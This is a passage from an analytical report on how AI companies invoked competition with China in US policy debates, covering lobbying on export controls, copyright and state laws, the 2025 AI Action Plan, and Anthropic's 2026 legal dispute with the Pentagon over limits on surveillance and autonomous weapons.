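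Meta was mainly worried about losing the right to publish its models. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, it called open-source models essential for beating China and warned that export controls on them would let companies like DeepSeek set the standard and spread "authoritarian values". It also wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use. Meta had already made its case for open source ten months before DeepSeek released R1, telling the Commerce Department that open source underpinned American leadership and national security (Meta, 2024). Platformer also reports that researchers had already used Meta's Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military, which Meta did not mention.

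Anthropic (2025) also endorsed American "dominance", but used it to argue for rather different policies. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, lists the company's requests: more government capacity to test models, tighter chip controls, better security at AI labs, 50 gigawatts of new power, faster government adoption and closer tracking of AI's economic effects. The list does not include copyright or state law. Anthropic had tested R1 and found that it answered most questions about biological weapons even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. It concluded that the government must be able to examine new models quickly, "foreign or domestic".

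Platformer, whose author disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, compared justifying AI testing on national security grounds to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter. An administration that disliked talk of AI safety might still accept testing for that reason.

### One threat, opposite requests

In response to R1, OpenAI asked for freer use of copyrighted data, Meta asked for freedom to publish model weights, and Anthropic asked for more testing. The companies disagreed about export controls on chips. Anthropic wanted tighter controls to protect a large American lead. Nvidia, which makes the chips, called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. IBM would accept controls on hardware but not on model weights, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025).

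Companies cite the need to keep America ahead of China when arguing for both tighter and looser export controls, so that need alone cannot settle which is right. The answer also depends on what an American lead consists of. If it consists of computing power, the government should keep chips away from China. If it consists of market share, the government should get American products into as many countries as possible, perhaps even China. Companies tend to choose the definition that suits their business. Nvidia sells chips abroad, and Meta gives its models away. Anthropic does neither, so the controls would do little harm to its business, though the testing it requested would have covered its own models too.

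### What the White House adopted

The administration published its plan in July 2025 and opened it by saying that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The table compares the main requests with the plan and with what the government was already doing.

| Request | Who made it | Result by July 2025 | Earlier policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster building of data centres and power supply | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Adopted | Already policy in part: Biden had begun to clear the way |
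| Faster government use of AI | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Adopted, especially for the Pentagon | Already policy in part under Biden |
| Freedom to publish open-weight models | Meta | Adopted: the plan encourages them | No federal ban existed |
| Government testing of models | Anthropic; OpenAI, if voluntary | Adopted on a voluntary basis | Already policy: a federal institute tested models |
| Promotion of American AI exports | OpenAI | Adopted, as "full-stack" export packages | A change of emphasis from Biden's controls |
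| Tighter chip controls | Anthropic | Adopted in part, mainly as better enforcement | Already policy since 2022 |
| Federal override of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Adopted in part: the plan discourages state rules but cannot cancel them | None |
| Protection for training on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Left out of the plan | An open question in the courts |
| A modified diffusion rule | OpenAI | Rejected: the Commerce Department rescinded the rule | Biden's rule of January 2025 |

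The companies got a good deal of what they wanted. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, although it still wanted strict export controls and standards for transparency. But most of these matches could have occurred even if nobody at the White House had read the submissions, and some of the influence probably ran from the government to the companies. NITRD's official page for the comments, *Comments Received in Response to*, traces the plan's aim to the January executive order, which predates the submissions. The companies then tailored their requests to that aim, and OpenAI put a sentence from the order at the top of the first page of its submission.

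The Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank that does not sell AI models, also asked for data centres, open models, security testing and export controls. The administration could have taken any of these ideas from the institute, from its own staff or from Biden administration documents.

If the companies did shape the plan, they probably didn't do so mainly through public comments. In Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, described the administration as "incredibly accessible". Michael Kratsios, who ran the science office that collected the comments, had been a managing director at Scale AI. Officials with such backgrounds might agree with the industry without being lobbied, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether an official already agreed or was persuaded.

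The companies' failures are more informative. OpenAI made a very strong national security claim, that America would lose the AI race without fair use, but the plan did not mention copyright. More than 400 Hollywood figures had signed a submission opposing the companies, and courts were already hearing cases about training on copyrighted work. Trump supported the companies' position when he launched the plan, but his remarks had no legal force.

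Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single second-hand remark, but it fits the worry that one country's talk of an AI race weakens advocates of caution in the other.

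### The attempt to override state laws

OpenAI had conceded in a footnote that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the AI race to China. In a statement that Abiri quotes, Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing that month called "Winning the AI Race" and said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

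The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Many of the senators who voted to remove it were hawkish on China, so they had evidently not rejected the premise. They had also heard from child safety campaigners and from state officials, including Republican governors, who wanted to keep their powers. Sacks told Transformer that it is an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", but this vote is a large exception.

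Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws kept campaigning for it. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive warned that a "patchwork" of state laws would let China surge ahead. In August Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to back candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Late in the year, an attempt to add an override to the annual defence bill failed. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

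Meanwhile, California and New York enacted their own AI safety laws. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December, has similar rules on safety plans and incident reports. SB 53 is milder than SB 1047 because it relies on disclosure, whereas the earlier bill would have imposed specific safety duties and made developers liable for breaking them. The industry's campaign, which included arguments about China, may have weakened California's law even though it did not prevent one.

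### From safety institutes to security institutes

In 2025 Britain and the United States both renamed their AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. The government said the institute would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security.

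The American companies had already mostly dropped the word "safety" from their submissions. Platformer counted one use each by OpenAI and Google, none by Meta, and by Anthropic only in the name of the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI in fact used the word at least three times, but none of those three uses referred to the danger of its own models. One was in a suggestion that the government might be "reimagining the US AI Safety Institute".

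Testing continued under the new names. During 2025, both institutes probed systems from OpenAI and Anthropic for weaknesses, and the companies fixed some of what they found. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it judged less capable and less secure than American ones.

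The effect on safety was therefore mixed. Research into weapons and hacking, which fitted the language of national security, survived the change, but the British institute dropped its work on bias. This gives some support to Anthropic's peanut butter strategy, since the government kept testing models for dangers that Anthropic cared about. Testing remained voluntary for developers, as it would under the White House accord of 2026.

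### The "Regulation Sacrifice" and who benefits

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win the AI race and deal with the damage afterwards. Unlike the many critics who dispute whether there is a race, Abiri accepts that countries are competing and asks whether deregulation would provide the security its supporters promise.

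Abiri argues that sacrificing safeguards for speed makes sense only if three things are true: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows innovation substantially, and the speed brings more security than the safeguards would have. He rejects all three. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so any advantage soon disappears. He also argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. For example, he credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD.

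"Mutually Assured Deregulation" argues that loosening AI rules weakens national security over three periods. In the near term, it leaves a country open to cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation. Later, it lets models help groups with modest resources make biological weapons. In the long run, it leads states to race to deploy AGI that nobody can control. Because each government loosens its rules to keep up with the others, all of them become more vulnerable.

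Abiri thinks the idea survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. His evidence about the companies is good for OpenAI but weaker for Anthropic. He counts Anthropic's call to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment" as a plea for regulatory relief, but Anthropic was probably talking about the government's own use of AI, the subject of one of its six requests. Anthropic's main request was for more testing.

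According to AI Now, once officials accept that AI firms serve the national interest, the firms can expect support from their own government and perhaps from others that want to keep up. They can also present demands for accountability as harmful to the country, and may eventually become too strategically important for the state to let them fail. AI Now argues that since about 2023, the arms race story has been used to support direct investment, subsidies and export controls, in addition to resisting regulation.

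The story can also hurt companies. Export controls closed a huge market to Nvidia and upset Oracle, and AI Now says the new arms race both helps and harms such firms. Nvidia responded by promoting "sovereign AI", the idea that every nation should build its own AI, which would give Nvidia many more government customers. AI Now also expects Washington to want something in return for its support, such as more work on defence.

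### When rules could cost a real lead

The companies could still be right about regulation, and Abiri's own figures can support them. If Chinese models are only two per cent behind, a delay of a few months could lose the lead, so a government that wants to stay ahead has more reason to worry about each delay. His point that leads don't last is a good argument against expecting permanent dominance, but a temporary lead might still matter in a crisis.

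OpenAI's complaint about enforcement also has some merit. California can fine a company with offices in San Francisco, but it can do much less about a Chinese developer that puts a model online for anyone to download. A costly rule would then burden American firms while the foreign model stayed available, and Californians might be no safer. Complying with fifty different sets of state rules would also be expensive, most of all for small companies with few lawyers.

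Some rules cause long delays. OpenAI wrote that federal security approval takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three under commercial standards, and that a transmission line can take ten years or more. These figures come from an interested party, but they do measure delay. OpenAI gave no comparable figure for any safety law. It cited the number of state bills instead, which is weak evidence of delay because most bills never pass and many would not affect a frontier developer.

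Chinese developers also face regulation. Beijing dropped a plan for blanket licensing from its 2023 measures on generative AI. Abiri interprets this as a concession to competitiveness, though he admits that outsiders can only infer Beijing's motives. Chinese developers must still file their algorithms, undergo security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". An American safety test would put American developers at a disadvantage only to the extent that it burdened them more than these requirements burden their Chinese competitors.

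The companies' case is therefore strongest against particular rules. Requiring a developer to publish tests that it already runs might take a few weeks of staff time. Requiring a licence before each release could delay it by months, and a government could reasonably reject that delay if the lead over China was only months long. A single binding federal standard would resolve conflicts between state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI instead asked for a voluntary scheme to replace the state rules.

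## Military use: the end of company bans and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

By the time OpenAI, Google and Meta asked the White House for help against China in March 2025, all three had relaxed their rules on military use. Anthropic had been supplying American defence agencies since 2024, but it ended up in court with the Pentagon in 2026 because it refused to lift its last two restrictions.

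### How three companies relaxed their rules

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" uses. On 10 January, OpenAI published a shorter policy that still banned harming people and developing or using weapons, but dropped the explicit ban on military use. OpenAI told reporters that it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It did not mention China or the defence of democracy in these explanations. Altman's op-ed, which relied on both, came six months later, after OpenAI had already made room for military customers in its policy.

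Meta's terms for Llama, its family of open-weight models, forbade use for military purposes, warfare and espionage. On 4 November 2024 the company kept the general ban but exempted American defence and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, justified the exemption by writing that America and other democracies would benefit if American open models beat China's. Meta's ban had not stopped researchers from using Llama for the Chinese military, since anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can ignore the terms attached. The exemption mattered mostly to American contractors, who are much more likely to obey a licence.

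Google's ban was the best known. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, the company listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025. In its new principles, it promises human oversight, due diligence and respect for international law and human rights, which leaves it to judge each project separately. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, explained the change by pointing to a global competition in which "democracies should lead in AI development". They wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together on AI, including for national security.

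All three companies also had a commercial reason to do military work: the Pentagon's AI budget was growing, and a company that refused the work would leave it to competitors. A year after Google cited democracy as a reason to remove limits on military work, Anthropic gave the same reason for keeping two of its own limits.

### What Anthropic sold and what it refused

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main model, in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and that July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Officials vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. Judge Rita Lin set out these facts, which neither side disputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary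 Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its ordinary customers. By January 2026, these terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human making the decision.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not object to military work itself. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 26 February 2026, begins with the "existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies". Amodei wrote that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. He was describing Anthropic as an instrument of the democracies, and the company's argument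 for a large lead over China rests on the same idea.

Amodei had different reasons for the two refusals. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He objected to surveillance mostly because of gaps in the law. In emails to the Pentagon, he argued that AI had changed what surveillance could achieve "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records, too many for any staff to read, and a model could assemble them into a detailed picture of each person's life. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

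Anthropic could not enforce either limit once the Pentagon was running the model. It could not see what users typed, alter the model or switch it off. The restrictions depended on the contract and on whatever Claude had learned in training about which requests to refuse.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two. From 4 December Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

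On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department under the new title of Secretary of War, extended the demand by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. His memorandum included a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In a long essay published that month, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies themselves. He was more deferential in a private email to Michael on 15 January, saying that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models fail and were not "second-guessing" the department's expertise.

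Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until the end of Friday, 27 February, to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts official use of a supplier's products. Alternatively, he might force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, under which the government can compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

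Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). He called access for all lawful purposes "a simple, common-sense request" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic replied that the department's latest contract language "made virtually no progress" on restricting either use, and Amodei wrote that he could not "in good conscience" agree (Fortune, 2026). According to another Fortune report (2026), more than 100 Google workers asked their company's chief scientist that day for similar limits on Gemini, eight years after the Maven protest and one year after Google deleted its ban.

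President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he posted that he would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how the military fights, and ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the designation and told everyone doing business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. He promised to replace Claude with "a better and more patriotic service".

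The formal papers followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memorandum Michael had written the day before. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, that it wanted to restrict the department "beyond what is in the law", and that it had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

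The dispute fits the theory of securitisation better than most lobbying by AI companies does. Trump and Hegseth declared a threat to soldiers' lives and used it to justify an exceptional measure, which took effect at once. They gave an American company a label that governments usually reserve for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic had itself been describing AI as a matter of national survival.

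### OpenAI's classified agreement

Hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced that it would supply AI for the Pentagon's classified work. The contract lets the department use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", subject to "applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI published this text together with three red lines of its own. Two of them, against mass domestic surveillance and against directing autonomous weapons, were limits that the Pentagon had just blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on. The third ruled out high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

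OpenAI relied on technical controls to reconcile its red lines with the contract. Its models run only in the cloud, so the Pentagon cannot install them on "edge devices" such as drones. OpenAI also runs the safety software, including programs called classifiers that look for forbidden uses. It promised not to supply models with the "guardrails off". It argued that these measures protected its red lines better than the usage policies that other labs mainly relied on.

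The argument is partly persuasive, because Anthropic could neither see nor block what the Pentagon did with Claude. But running a model in the cloud does not prevent people from using its answers to select targets. A dispute would be hard to settle if OpenAI's classifiers blocked a lawful order. The Pentagon could call the block a breach of a contract that allows all lawful purposes, while OpenAI could say that its controls were working as agreed. Amodei told his staff on 27 February that the arrangement was "safety theater", but he was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer.

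OpenAI said that the armed forces needed strong models because of "growing threats from potential adversaries" who were adopting AI, as quoted in Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. It also called for "deep collaboration between AI efforts and the democratic process". OpenAI and Anthropic used much the same language about democracies and their enemies. Altman had also publicly backed Anthropic's position, and ExecutiveGov quotes his "strong desire to see things de-escalate" away from legal action.

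### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. It challenged one designation, along with the orders from Trump and Hegseth, before Judge Lin in California. Challenges to the other designation go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

Lin soon suspended the measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the other law. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". The United States was then fighting Iran. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which quotes the order, employees of OpenAI and Google, retired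 military leaders and 149 former judges joined the case in support of Anthropic.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue, section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces, concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or subvert a national security system. Anthropic had no back door into Claude once the Pentagon installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it. Lin wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy AI from another company.

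The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Its case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The majority therefore did not need to find hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Judge Gregory Katsas relied on how Anthropic trains its models, and wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company "might manipulate Claude’s design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" that the department considered part of the contract. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

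The different statutes explain much of the disagreement. One covers "any person", so it can apply to an honest supplier that is not an adversary. But the statutes do not fully explain why Lin found retaliation and the D.C. Circuit found none. The appeals judges thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, whereas Lin pointed to officials' complaints about Anthropic's "arrogance". The courts were examining different orders, though officials issued them all within a week.

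The majority's reading of "manipulate" is very broad. Anthropic says in its petition for a rehearing that the judges took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That could cover every developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI, which keeps classifiers running after deployment, arguably controls its system more than Anthropic controlled Claude. OpenAI is safer from a designation because it accepted the Pentagon's clause, but that makes the designation look more like a way to win a contract dispute than to prevent sabotage. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law did not treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk.

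Under the rulings, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and tell contractors not to use it in defence work. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the wider measures, and the appeals ruling does not bar other federal agencies from buying from Anthropic. The company asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

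### Who should decide what the military may do with a model

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money or change the law, and courts can stop illegal conduct. The public cannot vote Amodei out. If a use of AI is lawful and an elected government has approved it, a supplier that forbids it is replacing a public decision with a private one. Hegseth had this in mind when he wrote that the American people would not leave their armed forces to "unelected tech executives".

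This argument also has a practical side. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. Anthropic probably meant to offer flexibility, but no commander would want to call a software company during an attack. Planning would also be difficult if many suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses. Thayer (2026) made the most measured version of the case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a "mission-critical AI vendor" that keeps control over lawful military uses.

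Anthropic's best argument starts from the difference between deciding what the military does and deciding what a company must sell. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another product. Switching would have let the elected government decide what the military does without making Anthropic act against its conscience, and it didn't require an order forbidding every military contractor to do any business with the company.

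No American statute bans autonomous weapons in general, and the Pentagon's directive on them is a policy it can rewrite. The Pentagon's promise to use a model only for lawful purposes is therefore partly a promise to follow rules it controls. Parnell said the Pentagon did not want either use, but his assurance did not bind a later secretary. It also made the Pentagon's refusal to put the two limits in writing harder to explain, except as a matter of principle.

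Anthropic has a stronger argument on weapons than on surveillance. A manufacturer that says its product is unreliable in some conditions is giving expert advice, which a customer would be unwise to ignore. Whether surveillance law has fallen behind technology is a political question, on which AI developers have no special authority. But a company does not need that authority to decline work it thinks is wrong. The Pentagon's claim is strongest when a supplier wants to approve individual operations, but in most of the record Anthropic asked for two fixed exclusions, known in advance.

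Michael has since described the dispute more broadly, telling CNBC on 20 November 2026 that Anthropic forbids use of its software for "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development" (reposted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that the company had agreed to drop nearly all its restrictions except those on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance.

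### When a product is "vital"

Amodei had told the government for years that AI was essential to the security of the democracies. Arguably, this weakened his position. If a technology is necessary for national survival, a private company looks like the wrong body to restrict its use, and officials have an obvious reason to take control. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act followed this reasoning. The D.C. Circuit used similar reasoning in April, when it gave the importance of "vital AI technology" in wartime as a reason not to intervene.

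Lin thought the threat contradicted the designation, since a company cannot easily be both essential to national security and a danger to it. But the two are partly compatible, because the more an army depends on a single supplier of ammunition, the more reason it has to worry about that supplier's conditions. The charge that Anthropic might sabotage its own model is much harder to reconcile with officials' reliance on Claude. They planned to keep using it for up to six months, and they used it to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

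Officials treated Anthropic's newer models as strategic assets too. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software, so that they could repair their systems. Ten days later Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials, and around the same time the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. Michael called the model "a separate national security moment". In the summer the government also placed temporary export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. These controls were compatible with the Pentagon's designation, because they covered foreign access and the designation covered the Pentagon's own purchases. Anthropic itself asks the government to treat advanced AI as a strategic technology, so it could have expected the government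 to treat its own models that way.

In his memorandum, Hegseth demanded the "any lawful use" clause from every AI supplier, whatever the supplier said about democracy or China, so Anthropic's language did not necessarily cause its trouble. A developer that had described its model as ordinary office software would have faced the same clause, and probably the same anger if it had refused publicly. Anthropic's talk of national survival did make it awkward for the company to object to government control in general. But its two specific refusals were consistent with that language, because a technology can be vital and still not be ready for certain jobs.

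A valuable product also gives its maker bargaining power. Michael kept negotiating after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, and the White House wanted to talk about Mythos within weeks of banning Claude. The designation did not ruin the company, which went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A smaller supplier with the same scruples might not have survived an order for the whole defence industry to drop it.

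Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported Anthropic by asking the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in part that the company's position strengthens America's global edge in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). As in the debate over export controls, both sides claimed that their policy would keep America ahead.

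### Do race claims lower military safety standards?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute think the damage begins earlier, when people accept that the country is in a race. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that developers have used a supposed arms race with China and speculative fears about human extinction to replace the strict safety standards of military engineering with weaker ones of their own.

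Their argument depends on a risk threshold, the level of danger above which somebody must act. They take the idea from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr suggested that nuclear power should expose a person to a yearly risk of death no higher than about one in 10,000, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought experts should measure risks and democratic institutions should decide how much risk was acceptable. The paper stresses that he developed these methods during a real arms race with the Soviet Union, so competition with a dangerous rival did not then seem a good reason to do without thresholds.

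In safety engineering, engineers first set a safety threshold for a particular system in a particular setting. One common scale has four levels. At the lowest, a safety function may fail between 1 and 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and at the highest no more than 0.01 per cent. Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets the threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI developers use these terms without following the method. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, treats a safety case as a source of targets, although its purpose is to show that a system meets targets set beforehand. Developers also test models on general puzzles and tasks without first establishing what the models will be used for.

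This part of the paper is persuasive. A model's score on a general test cannot show how often it would misidentify a target in bad weather, and a developer that cannot give a failure rate for a specific use has not shown that the use is safe. The paper also identifies a security problem: a military model built on a commercial one shares its training data and weaknesses, which gives adversaries more ways to attack the military model.

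The paper has much less evidence that claims about a race with China caused standards to fall. It relies mainly on policy documents, company frameworks and engineering standards. These show developers and officials talking about China while proposing looser methods of evaluation, but the paper does not compare what the Pentagon required of similar systems before and after such talk began. Its closest example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group set up to work out how to evaluate general-purpose AI models for defence. The group chose tests of general capability over traditional safety assessment, and the Pentagon then replaced it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Impatience, enthusiasm for the technology or a shortage of suitable methods could explain these decisions just as well as fear of China. At least one senior official had not lowered her standards. The paper quotes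 the Navy's chief information officer, who advised against operational use of commercial models because of their security weaknesses.

The events of 2026 partly support the paper. In his memorandum, Hegseth dismissed earlier ideas of responsible AI as utopian and made unrestricted access a condition of doing business, the kind of pressure on standards that Khlaaf and Myers West feared. But the pressure came from the customer, which complicates the paper's argument. In the same month that it revised its scaling policy, Anthropic, which spoke of defeating "autocratic adversaries", said its product was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. A company can evidently believe in a contest between states and still refuse some military uses.

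Khlaaf and Myers West would not want Anthropic to make the final decision either. Under Starr's principle, Amodei would report how often Claude makes a fatal error with a given weapon in given conditions. Elected representatives and regulators would then decide what error rate was tolerable, and the Pentagon would have to show that the weapon did not exceed it. Neither a contract clause that permits all lawful uses nor a usage policy that forbids the weapon sets such a rate.

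## Anthropic's argument for a large lead over China

Dario Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes, but he always believed that democracies should stay ahead of China in AI. He and Anthropic have argued this since 2024, mostly to win support for export controls on chips. In 2026 they added that a large American lead would also make AI safer, because companies that were far enough ahead could be more careful. OpenAI had instead cited Chinese competition as a reason for fewer rules.

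### From the "entente" to a safety buffer

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* set out an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the technology's other benefits with countries that supported it. As more of the world joined, even the coalition's worst adversaries would be better off if they stopped competing and took the benefits. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when liberal democracy seemed to have won the Cold War. He called the strategy his "current guess" and said that a forthcoming RAND paper laid out roughly the same plan. The physicist Max Tegmark observed that the strategy was gaining support in American and allied circles.

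DeepSeek's R1 seemed to undermine the plan, because a Chinese company had come close to American performance at lower cost despite the chip controls. A week after its release, Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls were now "even more existentially important". He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to need millions of chips. If China got that many, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and capital into military uses. Otherwise the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, and the United States and its allies might then make their lead permanent, because AI can help build better AI. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* said an American AI dystopia would be preferable to a Chinese one, but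 denied that these were the only choices.

In both essays Amodei wanted the lead for military and political reasons. He added a safety argument in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he admitted that taking time to build AI carefully was in "genuine tension" with the need to stay ahead of authoritarian states. He proposed slowing those states down by denying them chips for a few years, which he argued would give democracies a buffer they could "spend" on more careful development and still win comfortably.

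In *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May, Anthropic called for a lead over China of 12 to 24 months. It described two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington has cut off China's routes to American chips and models, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese labs are only a few months behind, and authoritarian governments shape the rules. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that the paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip licences and cloud access.

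Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

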